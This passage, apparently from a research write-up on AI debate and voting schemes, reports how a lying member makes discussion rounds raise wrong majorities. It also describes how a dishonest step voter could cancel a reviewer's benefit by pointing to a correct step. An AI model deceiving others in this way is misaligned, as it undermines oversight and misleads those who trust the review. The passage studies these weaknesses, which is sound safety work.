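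A compromise is to let members share their evidence once and then vote. When every member was honest, the three rounds of discussion after that exchange raised the rate of correct majorities by 11 points. With a liar present, those rounds raised the rate of wrong majorities by 16 points and barely changed the rate of correct ones.

Step votes could also help a reviewer by showing where a draft goes wrong. Gong and colleagues found that pointing to the correct location of an error improved the reviewer's answers more than a general warning did, while pointing to the wrong location didn't help. A dishonest step voter could therefore prevent this benefit by directing the reviewer to a correct step.
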